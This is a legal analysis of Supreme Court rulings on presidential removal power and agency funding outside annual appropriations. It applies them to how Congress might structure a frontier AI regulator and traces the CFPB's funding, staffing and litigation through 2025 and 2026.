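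In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court applied similar reasoning to a much more powerful official. Under a law passed by Congress, a special court appointed prosecutors called independent counsels to investigate senior government officials, and the Attorney General could fire them only for good cause. The Court upheld this protection because each counsel had a limited task and the Attorney General still had enough control over the counsel.

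*Slaughter* did not overrule either decision, and Roberts acknowledged that *Morrison* concerned inferior officers. But much of his reasoning applies to inferior officers too. He wrote that the President "may remove his subordinates at will". Inferior officers are subordinates, and prosecuting is an exercise of executive power whatever the prosecutor's rank.

A footnote in *Slaughter* gives some support to removal protection for inferior officers. Roberts quoted Justice Joseph Story, an influential nineteenth-century commentator, who thought that Congress could not limit the President's removal power, "at least" where it could not delegate the appointment. Congress can delegate the appointment of inferior officers, so Story's qualification fits *Perkins* well. The Court will probably keep *Perkins* for officers with narrow technical duties, but protection for an independent prosecutor like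 the one in *Morrison* is at much greater risk.

*Slaughter* has also removed one objection to protecting inferior officers. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the Court objected that two layers of protection separated the President from the accounting board. Now that the President can probably fire the heads of regulatory commissions at will, an inferior officer under them would usually have only one layer. A President who wanted to remove a protected examiner could order the commissioners to look for good cause, and replace them if they refused.

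Two recent cases limit how much authority a protected inferior officer can have. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges who could cancel a patent, and no superior in the executive branch could review the decision. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed them as inferior officers, but the Court held that only a principal officer could have such final authority. It solved the problem by letting the director of the patent office, whom the President can fire, review their decisions.

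*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) concerned a panel of volunteer experts whose recommendations determine which preventive treatments health insurers must cover for free. The Court held that the members were inferior officers, largely because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could fire them at will and block their recommendations before they took effect.

Together with *Slaughter*, these cases make it hard for Congress to give an official both removal protection and the power to make final decisions. Suppose Congress gave a regulator's chief model examiner for-cause protection and the final word on whether an AI system was safe to release. The examiner would probably be a principal officer under *Arthrex*, and the President could then remove the examiner at will under *Slaughter*. To keep the protection, Congress would have to let a superior whom the President can fire overrule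 the examiner. The examiner could then put an unwelcome finding in writing and keep the job, but the superior could still approve the system.

### Which powers would make an AI regulator executive?

No court has classified the powers of a frontier AI regulator. The table applies the tests in *Slaughter* to eight powers that Congress might give such a regulator, on the assumption that it would use them on private developers.

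| Power | Executive? | How sure | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing developers or systems | Yes | Very likely | The regulator decides whether a company may act, though *Slaughter* did not discuss licences |
| Binding safety rules | Yes | Almost certain | The FTC's power to make rules with the force of law was executive |
| Orders to halt training | Yes | Almost certain | They resemble the orders the FTC issues after deciding a case itself |
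| Penalties | Yes | Almost certain | They punish a company for breaking a statute, rule or order |
| Lawsuits | Yes | Almost certain | *Buckley* and *Slaughter* both treat the choice to sue as executive |
| Compulsory testing | Probably | Fairly likely | The regulator imposes a duty on a company, but testing only to inform Congress could fall under *Buckley* |
| Incident investigation | Depends on the design | Uncertain | Voluntary fact-finding for Congress is safest; demanding evidence for enforcement is executive |
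| Published reports | Probably not | Fairly likely, if the reports have no legal effect | Informing Congress and the public resembles the work *Buckley* allowed |

The first five powers are the ones that would let a regulator stop a dangerous system, but a President could very probably fire the head of an agency that had any of them. Congress could not avoid this by giving the agency a lot of research and only a little enforcement. Roberts wrote that the Court had long ago abandoned the idea that a power can be only partly executive.

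Compulsory testing is the hardest case. If developers had to submit each new system for testing and the results went to Congress, the regulator could argue that it was gathering facts for future legislation. That argument would be much weaker if a failed test blocked the system's release or led to a penalty. Even without either consequence, the government could reply that forcing a company to hand over a system is already carrying out a mandate against a private party.

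Publishing reports can also become an executive function if Congress attaches legal consequences to them. The health panel in *Braidwood* published recommendations, and a statute required insurers to follow some of them. If developers could release only systems that an expert body had rated as safe, the ratings would work like licences.

### Could AI have an exception like the Federal Reserve's?

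A frontier AI regulator with real enforcement powers would need a new exception to the President's removal power, and the best argument for one starts from the reasons Hamilton gave for an independent bank. A President facing an election may want low interest rates now even if they cause inflation later. He may also want AI companies to release a powerful system quickly, because voters would see the economic benefits before any harm. And if companies or foreign governments suspected that the regulator approved systems to please the White House, its approval would not reassure them.

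Supporters of an exception could add that *Cook* allows for new circumstances. Roberts refused to leave the central bank "trapped in amber", and he accepted a fairly loose match between the Board of Governors and two banks that had no regulatory role. If the principle is that some decisions need protection from short-term politics, it could cover AI regulation as well as monetary policy.

Roberts, however, stated the principle much more narrowly. He wrote about monetary policy, and traced its independence through particular institutions Congress created in 1791, 1816 and 1913. In a footnote, he warned that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve more regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". If the Federal Reserve may not be able to take on unrelated regulation and keep its protection, a new agency with no connection to monetary policy has a weaker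 claim to protection.

The first Congresses did not create any body independent of the President that tested dangerous technology and could stop private companies from using it. Supporters of an independent AI regulator can fairly reply that those Congresses had no such technology to regulate. But under *Slaughter* the President's power to fire is the general rule, and an exception needs historical support. The lack of an early precedent therefore counts against the agency, even if there is none only because the problem is new.

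A broader principle would also undo *Slaughter*. Short-term politics can also distort decisions about pollution, medicines and consumer fraud, and the Court had just refused to protect the FTC, which polices consumer fraud. The majority dismissed the hope that officials independent of the President would create "a promised land of technocratic governance". A judge who accepted the argument for protecting an AI regulator would need to explain why the FTC had lost its protection.

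Kavanaugh's concurrence offers little more support for protecting a new AI regulator. He relied on more than a century of practice, the government's concession that the Federal Reserve's protection was valid, and the danger of upsetting an institution that the world economy depended on. A new AI regulator would have no such history, and a President who opposed its independence would have no reason to make the same concession. A future Court could still extend *Cook*, but Congress would take a large risk by relying on a plan for controlling dangerous AI systems that works only if the regulator is protected from removal.

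## Can Congress fund an agency outside annual appropriations?

Yes, Congress can do this. In May 2024 the Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve's earnings rather than annual appropriations. *Slaughter* concerned dismissals, not funding, so Congress could probably fund a frontier AI regulator in a similar way even if it could not protect the regulator's heads from being fired. But in 2024 the Court ruled on only one constitutional objection to such funding, and Congress can always repeal the law that provides it.

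### What a yearly vote gives Congress and the President

Under the Appropriations Clause in Article I of the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". Congress passes a new appropriations law each year for most agencies. An agency's supporters therefore have to win a vote in both chambers to keep it running, and either chamber can cut off its money by doing nothing. With standing funding, the agency keeps its money unless its opponents pass a law to take it away, and the President can veto that law.

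The framers knew from English history how much control a legislature could gain by voting regularly on funding. After the Revolution of 1688, Parliament granted many of the Crown's revenues for limited periods, so the King's ministers had to return every year to ask for money and often had to make concessions to get it.

The Atlanta Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, describes how Congress also used its control over the budget of the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight to weaken that agency's supervision of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies.

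The yearly process also gives the President influence through OMB, which can revise an agency's budget request and then controls the release, or apportionment, of the money Congress votes. In a February 2025 executive order quoted by Utility Dive, President Trump told OMB's director to adjust independent agencies' apportionments "to advance the president's policies and priorities". OMB can still control apportionment when an agency's funding doesn't depend on a yearly vote, so Congress separately exempted the Bureau's money from it.

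### The Fifth Circuit's objection

The case against the Bureau's funding began with a 2017 rule on payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that borrowers usually repay from their next wages. Many lenders collect by withdrawing money from the borrower's bank account. The rule barred lenders from trying again after two failed withdrawals in a row unless the borrower gave new permission, because each failed attempt can cost the borrower a fee.

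Two trade associations of lenders sued in 2018, lost in a federal district court in Texas, and appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. Writing for a three-judge panel in *Cmty Fin Assoc America v. CFPB*, Judge Cory Wilson (2022) rejected most of their arguments. He held that the Bureau had authority to write the rule and that Congress had given it enough guidance, but that its funding violated the Appropriations Clause.

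Judge Wilson's main complaint was what he called a "double insulation" from Congress's purse strings. The Bureau takes its money from the Federal Reserve, which also earns its income outside the appropriations process, so Congress could not pressure the Bureau through an annual vote on the Federal Reserve's budget either. He added that the Bureau could keep what it did not spend and that the appropriations committees had no power to review the transfers.

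The Bureau replied that Congress had approved all this by statute. Judge Wilson thought a statute was not enough, because the clause requires an appropriation and obliges Congress to keep using its power over money. As evidence against the Bureau, he cited Dodd-Frank's provision that its funds were not "appropriated monies", which Congress had included to insulate the Bureau.

Judge Wilson never explained what turns an ordinary spending law into an appropriation, which weakens his reasoning. He wrote that wherever the line was, the Bureau had crossed it. He relied on a combination of features, including the Bureau's wide powers and the President's ability, since *Seila Law*, to fire the Director at will. In his view, the President now controlled an agency that could both enforce the law and choose its own budget.

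The court cancelled the payday rule. Judge Wilson accepted that the lenders had to show that the funding had harmed them, but he held that they had easily done so because the Bureau had no other money to write the rule with. The same argument could have applied to almost everything the Bureau had done since it opened. A successful challenge to an agency's funding is therefore more dangerous to the agency than a successful challenge to its removal protection. The Bureau kept operating after *Seila Law* allowed the President to fire its Director at will, but it could not have operated without lawful funding.

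### What counts as an appropriation

In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd.* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit. Justice Thomas, who had called for the end of *Humphrey's Executor* four years earlier, wrote for the majority. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson joined him.

Thomas first confirmed that the clause applied to the Bureau. The Federal Reserve's surplus would otherwise go to the Treasury, and Congress could not escape the clause by diverting the money before it got there. He then defined an appropriation as a law that "authorizes expenditures from a specified source of public money for designated purposes". Dodd-Frank met both requirements by naming the Federal Reserve System's combined earnings as the source and paying the Bureau's expenses in carrying out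 its duties as the purpose.

He found support for this undemanding definition in the Constitution's text. Another clause forbids Congress to appropriate money for an army for more than two years at a time, so the framers evidently knew how to set a time limit, but they set none for other spending.

Thomas also found that legislatures often granted money on loose terms before the Constitution was ratified. Parliament gave the King money for life to run his household and the civil government, and it often let the Crown spend "any Sum not exceeding" a stated amount. In 1788 Massachusetts devoted all the revenue from one set of duties to supporting its government, without fixing a total.

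The First Congress did much the same. In 1789 it let the executive spend any amount up to $137,000 on the War Department. In 1803 Congress offered President Jefferson $50,000 for gunboats, and he reported that he had not needed it. Some early agencies did not depend on a yearly vote. Customs collectors kept fees from merchants, such as $2.50 for the arrival of a ship of 100 tons or more, and those in the largest ports also earned half a percent of the duties they collected. The Post Office used postage to pay for carrying the mail.

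The lenders argued that the Bureau was choosing its own budget. Justice Thomas answered that Congress had set the maximum and the Director could ask for less but not more, much as Jefferson had spent less on gunboats than Congress allowed. The lenders also objected that the funding never expired, but the funding for the Post Office and the customs service hadn't expired either.

The lenders argued that those early agencies were different because customers could refuse to pay them. Thomas replied that they had not explained why this difference affected whether a law was an appropriation. That seems right as constitutional law, but the power payers have over an agency is a serious practical problem for anyone designing one.

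The lenders' last argument was that Congress could fund every civilian agency this way and leave the executive free of any financial check. Thomas did not deny this, but said that the Appropriations Clause prevents spending without a law and is not the source of Congress's wider power over money. The lenders had offered no reading of "appropriation" that required more than a source of money and a purpose for spending it.

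### Kagan's concurrence and Alito's dissent

Justice Kagan agreed with Thomas and added evidence from after the founding. By 1880 Congress had passed 138 laws with standing appropriations. By 2022 spending that needed no periodic vote made up nearly two-thirds of the federal budget. No federal bank regulator relied on ordinary appropriations, and the Bureau had taken most of its powers from those regulators.

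Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined her. Kavanaugh and Barrett later voted in *Slaughter* to end the FTC's removal protection, despite more than a century of practice supporting it. The two issues differ because modern funding practice matches what the First Congress did, whereas the *Slaughter* majority thought the early history of removal conflicted with modern practice. Standing funding is therefore on firmer legal ground than removal protection was even before 2026.

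Justice Jackson wrote separately that Congress had wanted to stop powerful companies from capturing the appropriations process, and that judges should not invent limits on how it did so.

Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that "appropriation" was a technical term whose meaning came from Parliament's struggle with the Crown, not from dictionaries. He wrote that a Stuart king would have envied the Bureau's financial autonomy. No earlier agency had combined all the features of the Bureau's funding: it was permanent, the Director chose the amount up to a cap, and the money came from another body that earned it from private parties. The Bureau could also keep and invest what it did not spend, and had built up nearly $340 million by September 2022.

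He also thought the majority's early examples were much narrower than the Bureau. Congress had written the customs and postal fees into law in detail, both agencies had limited tasks, and both had to hand their surplus to the Treasury. Modern bank regulators, unlike the Bureau, charge the companies they supervise.

These differences are real, but Alito did not show which of them stops a law from being an appropriation. He said the clause requires "legislative control over the source and disposition" of public money. Thomas replied that Congress had exercised that control when it specified the source and purpose of the Bureau's money. Alito's history shows why legislatures wanted power over spending, but it is weaker evidence that the Constitution forbids Congress from using that power once and leaving the arrangement in place.

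Alito was more persuasive when he warned that *Seila Law* had given the President influence over how much the Director requests. *Slaughter* has since given the President the same influence over commissions that set their own budgets.

### What the ruling left open

Thomas called the question "narrow" and said there might be other constitutional limits on how Congress creates and funds an agency. The lenders had also argued that Congress unlawfully delegated its power to appropriate money, but the Fifth Circuit refused to consider that argument because they raised it too late.

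The Court did not rule on an agency whose budget has no cap. Thomas's definition does not mention a cap, and Alito read it as allowing an agency to take as much as it wants forever. But Thomas relied on the Bureau's cap when he rejected the claim that the Bureau set its own budget, so a statute without a cap would be open to challenge.

The justices also did not decide what should happen to an agency's rules if its funding is unlawful. The Supreme Court's statement of the question (2023) included whether the Fifth Circuit was right to cancel the payday rule, but the justices did not need to answer that once they found the funding valid. If a court finds another agency's funding unlawful, companies can still argue that everything the funding paid for should be cancelled too.

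The ruling also does not entitle an agency to keep its funding. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that Congress could still change the Bureau's funding by legislation. The Regulatory Review's *Why the Court's CFPB Decision Is Correct and Important* (2024) defended the decision but argued that time limits on agency funding are generally a good idea.

### Collecting fees and being free to spend them

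Many regulators charge the companies they oversee, but an agency needs legal authority to spend the money as well as to collect it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, have both. The SEC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors, collect fees but must wait for Congress to decide how much they may spend.

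| Regulator | Main source of money | Who sets the amount | Must Congress vote each year? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Bureau | Federal Reserve earnings | Director, up to a cap in the statute | No |
| OCC | Charges on banks | The agency | No |
| FDIC | Charges on insured banks | The agency | No |
| SEC | Appropriation, offset by fees on securities trades | Congress | Yes |
| NRC | Appropriation, mostly recovered through fees on licence holders and applicants | Congress | Yes |

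The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, are the only financial regulators that go through the annual appropriations process, according to Orrick's *CRS report on CFPB budget and funding structure receives update* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* also distinguishes regulators that set their own budgets from those whose budgets Congress sets.

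The phrase "fee-funded" can mislead. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 requires the NRC to recover most of its budget from the industry, but the commission still needs Congress's permission to spend. If Congress cuts its budget, it cannot make up the difference by charging reactor owners more. Congress can also forbid it to spend the money on a particular rule. A frontier AI regulator modelled on the NRC would cost taxpayers little, but Congress would have as much control over its budget as if taxpayers paid for everything.

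### How closely Congress must guide an agency that raises money

The Appropriations Clause governs how public money is spent. An agency that raises its money by charging companies also faces the objection that Congress has given away its power to tax. The Bureau avoided this objection because its budget comes from the Federal Reserve rather than from charges on lenders.

The Supreme Court considered that objection in a case about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, including for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools and libraries. Congress did not set a rate or a maximum. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the payments were taxes and that Congress therefore had to give the FCC stricter guidance than usual.

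The Fifth Circuit struck down the scheme because of the combination of Congress's broad grant of authority and the FCC's reliance on a private company to work out the charges. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 on 27 June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It found that the company only gave advice and that the FCC made the decisions.

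Justice Kagan's majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* applied the usual nondelegation test, which asks whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. According to the decision's official summary, Congress must make clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. The FCC defended the statute on the grounds that it lists six principles for the subsidies, identifies who must pay and limits what the money is for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

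The majority also relied on a limit on how much the FCC may collect. Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025) explains that the FCC may collect only what is "sufficient" for the programmes. Kagan rejected the argument that Congress must always state a numerical maximum, according to *Supreme Court Delays Delegation's Reckoning for Another Day*, a critical commentary in the conservative Daily Signal.

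Justice Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented and agreed with the challengers that the payments were a tax, as Hogan Lovells' *US Supreme Court upholds FCC's Universal Service Fund framework* reports. A year earlier, Thomas had written the opinion upholding the Bureau's funding. His votes are consistent because a law can properly authorise an agency to spend money and still give it too much freedom to decide what companies must pay.

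A fee for a frontier AI regulator would therefore be safest if Congress named the class of developers who must pay, listed the work the fee could fund and limited the total to the cost of that work. A dollar cap is not essential after *Consumers' Research*, but it would give challengers less to attack under either ruling. The list of permitted work matters because developers could object if their fees paid for general research on AI and employment, much as Alito objected in 2024 to using charges for specific services to pay for unrelated government work.

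### A fee on a handful of developers

Even a lawful fee can leave an agency dependent on the companies it regulates. Suppose an AI regulator needs $300 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, paying $50 million each. If Congress fixed the fee at that amount and one developer dropped out, the agency would lose a sixth of its budget. If the agency could instead divide its full costs among the remaining five, each would pay $60 million, or 20% more.

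Congress might prefer to charge by size, for example by how much computing power each company uses for training. Suppose developer A accounts for 40% of the total, B for 25%, and the other four for 8.75% each.

| Developer | Fee with all six paying | Fee if A drops out and the budget stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $120 million | Nothing |
| B | $75 million | $125 million |
| C, D, E and F | $26.25 million each | $43.75 million each |

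Without A, the agency must either cut its spending by 40% or raise everyone else's fee by two-thirds. By contrast, if 1,000 banks split the same $300 million equally, each would pay $300,000, and if one left, each of the others would pay about $300 more.

Developer A could cause this problem without closing down, by moving its training abroad, falling below the payment threshold, or withholding the fee while it challenged the law in court. Warren described lenders escaping a strict regulator by changing their legal form. An AI regulator would have more to lose from one such move because so few developers would pay its fees.

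Enforcement could also reduce the agency's income. If the fee depended on current training and the agency ordered A to stop training, the agency could lose up to $120 million a year, which would give officials a financial reason to let a dangerous training run continue. Basing each year's fee on the previous year's computing would delay the loss, and a reserve of $120 million would cover one full year without A's fees.

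The Bureau does not have this problem, because no lender can reduce the Bureau's budget by leaving the market. Congress could give an AI regulator the same protection by permanently appropriating a fixed annual sum from the Treasury. The regulator could still charge developers a fee and pay the proceeds into the Treasury, so that taxpayers recovered the cost without the agency's budget depending on any one company.

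## How well did independent funding protect the Bureau in 2025 and 2026?

Independent funding did little to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from a President who wanted it to do less, because the Director decides how much money to request and the President can replace the Director. No lender can cut off the Bureau's money, but in 2025 its acting director declined to request it. Federal courts kept the Bureau open by blocking mass layoffs and rejecting the legal argument for not requesting funds. Even so, the Bureau lost almost 40% of its staff between January 2025 and July 2026 and nearly stopped bringing new enforcement cases.

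### The stop-work orders of February 2025

On 31 January 2025 President Trump named the Treasury Secretary acting director of the Bureau. *Seila Law* allowed him to do this before Director Rohit Chopra's term ended. A week later Trump gave the job to Russell Vought, the director of OMB. In 2010 Congress had exempted the Bureau's funding from OMB's control, but that exemption gave the Bureau much less protection once the head of OMB also ran it.

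The fullest official account of what followed is *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the inspector general that the Bureau shares with the Federal Reserve. On 3 February the acting director ordered staff to stop enforcement work and court cases unless he approved the work or the law required it. On 8 February Vought extended the order to supervision and investigations. Two days later he told employees to stop all work and to seek written approval for anything urgent.

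Staff paused 274 examinations of companies, 189 monitoring reviews and 80 investigations. On 14 February a manager told employees to take paid leave unless they had other instructions. In the two weeks to 22 February they recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equivalent to about 1,447 full-time employees being on leave for the whole period. The Bureau could still pay its staff, so the work did not stop for lack of money.

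The Bureau also dismissed 182 employees on probation or fixed terms, and halted almost all of its 525 contracts with suppliers. One supplier supported the database that passes consumers' complaints to companies. The Bureau sent companies no complaints from 11 to 27 February, and its staff discovered the problem only when they resumed work on 3 March.

On 2 March the Bureau's chief legal officer told staff to do any work the law required without waiting for his approval, but he did not explain which work that was. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the Bureau to have a complaints unit and offices for older people and members of the armed forces, but it sets no minimum number of examinations or investigations. Some complaint handling and market research therefore resumed in early March, while by January 2026 the Bureau had let staff restart only 14 of the 274 examinations they had paused.

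### *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*

The union representing the Bureau's employees sued on 9 February 2025, arguing that Vought was dismantling an agency that only Congress could abolish. Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the federal district court in Washington thought the union would probably win. On 28 March she ordered the Bureau to reinstate the employees it had dismissed and barred it from carrying out mass layoffs or cancelling contracts wholesale while the case continued.

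On 11 April the appeals court let the Bureau lay people off if it first assessed in detail whether it needed them for work the statute required. Six days later the Bureau sent notices to more than 1,400 people under a plan to cut about 87% of its workforce, and told them they would lose access to its computer systems the next day. Judge Jackson suspended the notices until she could decide whether the Bureau had made the required assessment. On 28 April the appeals court barred layoff notices for the rest of the appeal.

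A divided three-judge appeals panel ruled for the government on 15 August. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument*, the panel reasoned that the union had not identified a final decision for a court to review, and that federal employees must take job disputes through the procedure in civil-service law. That procedure has employees bring complaints to bodies such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, where Trump had already fired a member. Such bodies can decide whether a worker lost a job unfairly, but not whether an agency still has enough staff to do what Congress requires.

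The panel's ruling never took effect. On 17 December the full appeals court set it aside, and in February 2026 all 11 judges heard the case. The government argued that even sweeping layoffs and stop-work orders are lawful management decisions if Congress has not prescribed staffing levels or spending. Several judges asked what limit this argument had, since it seemed to let an agency head halt all the agency's work indefinitely. The union replied that the President may not use management decisions to achieve what requires Congress to repeal a statute.

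In March the Bureau proposed a smaller cut that would keep about 556 of its 1,174 employees, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court* reported. On 19 June the full court sent the case back to Judge Jackson to consider whether the new plan justified changing her order. The court refused to let the cuts begin at once or to give her a 45-day deadline, according to Cai (2026) in *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*.

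The two sides then asked Judge Jackson to pause the case so that Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for Director, could decide whether he wanted the plan. Mondaq's *CFPB And NTEU Jointly Seek, And Obtain, Stay Of Litigation* reports that she agreed on 10 July and left the ban on layoffs in force. If the Senate has not confirmed a Director by 3 January 2027, the parties must tell her the next day whether the pause should continue. Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson's Nomination To Lead CFPB* reports that the committee approved Johnson by 13 votes to 11 in September. By then Mark Paoletta had replaced Vought as acting director. The Bureau still had no confirmed Director at the start of December 2026.

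Temporary court orders have protected the Bureau's staff for most of two years. The full appeals court has not decided the main question, whether a President can disable an agency by laying off its staff.

### How Congress cut the cap

While the appeal was under way, Congress lowered the limit on what the Bureau may draw from the Federal Reserve. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed on 4 July 2025, changed the limit from 12% of the Federal Reserve System's 2009 operating expenses to 6.5%. The yearly adjustment for labour costs still applies. The effect is easiest to see by applying the new percentage to figures from before the change:

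- Before any indexing: 6.5% × $4.98 billion = $323.7 million, instead of $597.6 million
- Fiscal year 2024: $785.4 million × (6.5 ÷ 12) = $425.4 million, a reduction of $360 million

In both cases the cap falls by about 46%. The lower cap would have covered only 58% of the $729 million that the Bureau requested in 2024. It would also have been less than the $537 million that the Bureau requested in 2020, during Trump's first term.

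The Bureau spent $549.6 million from January 2025 to January 2026, an annual rate of about $507 million. Two more years of indexing would have raised the 2024 figure to only about $450 million, so the Bureau had to shrink under any leadership. But the cap did not require the further layoffs it proposed in 2026. In July 2026 its chief financial officer declared that it could operate indefinitely at its current staffing under the lower cap, provided its spending grew no faster than the labour-cost index. National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026) reports that he credited savings, greater efficiency and staff departures. The proposal to halve the remaining workforce was therefore a choice about how much the Bureau should do.

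Standing funding worked much as its designers could have expected. Republicans in Congress had wanted to control the Bureau's budget since 2011, but reducing the cap required a law, and for fourteen years they could not pass one. They succeeded in 2025, when they held both chambers and the presidency and used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending or tax bill by a simple majority.

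Some of the Bureau's opponents want to go further. Vought told Congress in 2026 that he would prefer to abolish the Bureau, and that he did not understand why Congress would fund any agency outside the annual appropriations process, according to Mondaq's *Vought Tells Congress CFPB Needs Major Changes, Even Abolishment*. National Law Review's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Legislation to Place CFPB Under Congressional Appropriations* reported that a House committee voted 28 to 21 in September to approve a bill that would put the Bureau under that process.

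That bill will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, according to Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026), but the new majority would still struggle to raise the cap again because Trump could veto the change.

### The dispute over "combined earnings"

Dodd-Frank requires the Federal Reserve to fund the Bureau from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve System. While the Federal Reserve made large profits, it mattered little whether "earnings" meant income before or after expenses. The distinction became important when the Federal Reserve's interest payments exceeded its income.

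In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that "combined earnings" meant profit after interest expenses. The Federal Reserve was making a loss on that measure, so OLC reasoned that the Bureau had nothing to request. Vought adopted this reading and declined to ask for more money.

Suppose the Federal Reserve receives $150 billion in a year and pays out $160 billion in interest. If "earnings" means revenue, the Bureau can draw on the $150 billion, and a $425 million transfer would take less than 0.3% of it. If "earnings" means profit, the Federal Reserve has lost $10 billion and the Bureau gets nothing, however much its Director thinks it needs.

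OLC's reading has some support. Companies often use "earnings" to mean profit, and Justice Thomas's 2024 opinion upholding the Bureau's funding described the money as surplus that would otherwise have gone to the Treasury. But the Court was deciding whether the statute was a valid appropriation, and did not rule on what happens in a year without a surplus.

Three district judges have rejected OLC's reading. In the union's case, Judge Jackson held on 30 December 2025 that the phrase covers everything the Federal Reserve earns before it deducts expenses. Judge Edward Davila in California agreed in March 2026, as did Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon on 25 September. National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* sets out Judge Aiken's reasons. She found that "earnings" ordinarily means revenue, and noted that OLC had subtracted only interest, not the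 Federal Reserve's other expenses. She also thought it unlikely that Congress meant the Bureau's income to depend on interest rates.

Her point about the other expenses especially weakens OLC's argument, because subtracting only interest from income gives neither revenue nor profit. The structure of the statute also supports her, since it would be odd for Congress to shield the cap from later changes in the Federal Reserve's finances but let the Bureau's funding stop whenever the Federal Reserve made a loss.

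The judges in California and Oregon also held that the Director has a duty to request funds. Under the statute, the Federal Reserve "shall transfer" the amount the Director determines to be reasonably necessary, and it cannot do so unless he requests it. In a case brought by 22 states and the District of Columbia, Judge Aiken held that refusing to request funds violated both the Administrative Procedure Act and the constitutional separation of powers. The Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) describes her ruling as the first in the dispute on constitutional grounds.

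These are trial-court decisions, so other judges do not have to follow them and higher courts may reverse them. Still, they have made OLC's theory hard to use. In July 2026, the chief financial officer stated that the Bureau could operate indefinitely under the cap. This assumed that money from the Federal Reserve would keep coming, even though OLC had concluded eight months earlier that there was none to request.

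### What happened to the Bureau's work

The table compares the Bureau's work before and after the change of leadership. Its figures come from the Federal Reserve OIG and GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (1 December 2026). The exact staff numbers come from Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, which quotes GAO.

| Measure | Before | After |
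| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 1,748 in January 2025 | 1,069 in July 2026 |
| Examinations | 200 completed in 2024 | 64 planned for 2026 |
| Examinations under way in early 2025 | 274 paused in February | 83% of ongoing examinations closed |
| New enforcement cases | Between 8 and 56 a year | One under the new priorities |
| Existing enforcement cases | 34 in January 2025 | 57% dismissed or withdrawn |

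The count of 34 existing cases comes from an earlier GAO review, which Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026) summarised. When GAO did that review, the Bureau had dismissed 17 of them, 16 "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring the same claims again. A later Director could hire new examiners and open new investigations, but could not revive those 16 cases.

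The Bureau had also withdrawn 70 guidance documents and proposed rules. In the year to June 2026, it closed about 40% of its pending investigations and ended 16 final orders against companies early, according to its own report to Congress, as described in National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*.

The Bureau says these changes reduce the burden on companies and keep it within its legal authority. It described most of the lawsuits it inherited from Chopra as overreach, and said it would concentrate on cases with identifiable victims, especially service members and veterans. A new head of any executive agency may change its priorities in this way. The figures are therefore good evidence that the President controlled the Bureau, but they do not prove that he broke the law.

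They also give little idea of how the Bureau's leaders made decisions. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), published in January, records that the Bureau declined to meet the auditors, citing the litigation. The Bureau called GAO's draft inaccurate and biased but identified no errors. By December it had answered many of GAO's questions, but not those about trends and priorities in supervision.

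The 679 people who left after January 2025 retired or resigned, so the ban on layoffs did not help keep them. The Bureau had offered staff a government-wide deferred resignation scheme, cut their benefits and closed its regional offices. In May 2026 it announced that everyone would have to work in Washington, which Cai said was likely to drive resignations. That plan is on hold until a confirmed Director reviews it. The statute's rules on pay could not stop a head who wanted a smaller agency from making the job unattractive in other ways.

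### What the courts could and could not compel

Standing funding protected the Bureau much better from Congress than from its own head, but it also made the court orders against him more useful. If the Bureau had depended on annual appropriations, a hostile Congress could have given it no money, and no judge could have ordered legislators to pass a spending bill. Because Dodd-Frank had already authorised the money, a court only had to order an official to request it.

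But the duty to request funds does not specify an amount. The Director still decides what is "reasonably necessary", and one who plans fewer examinations can honestly conclude that the Bureau needs less money. The Bureau's work was hard to protect for the same reason. Courts could protect the complaints unit because the statute requires one, but the statute sets no minimum number of examinations that a judge could enforce.

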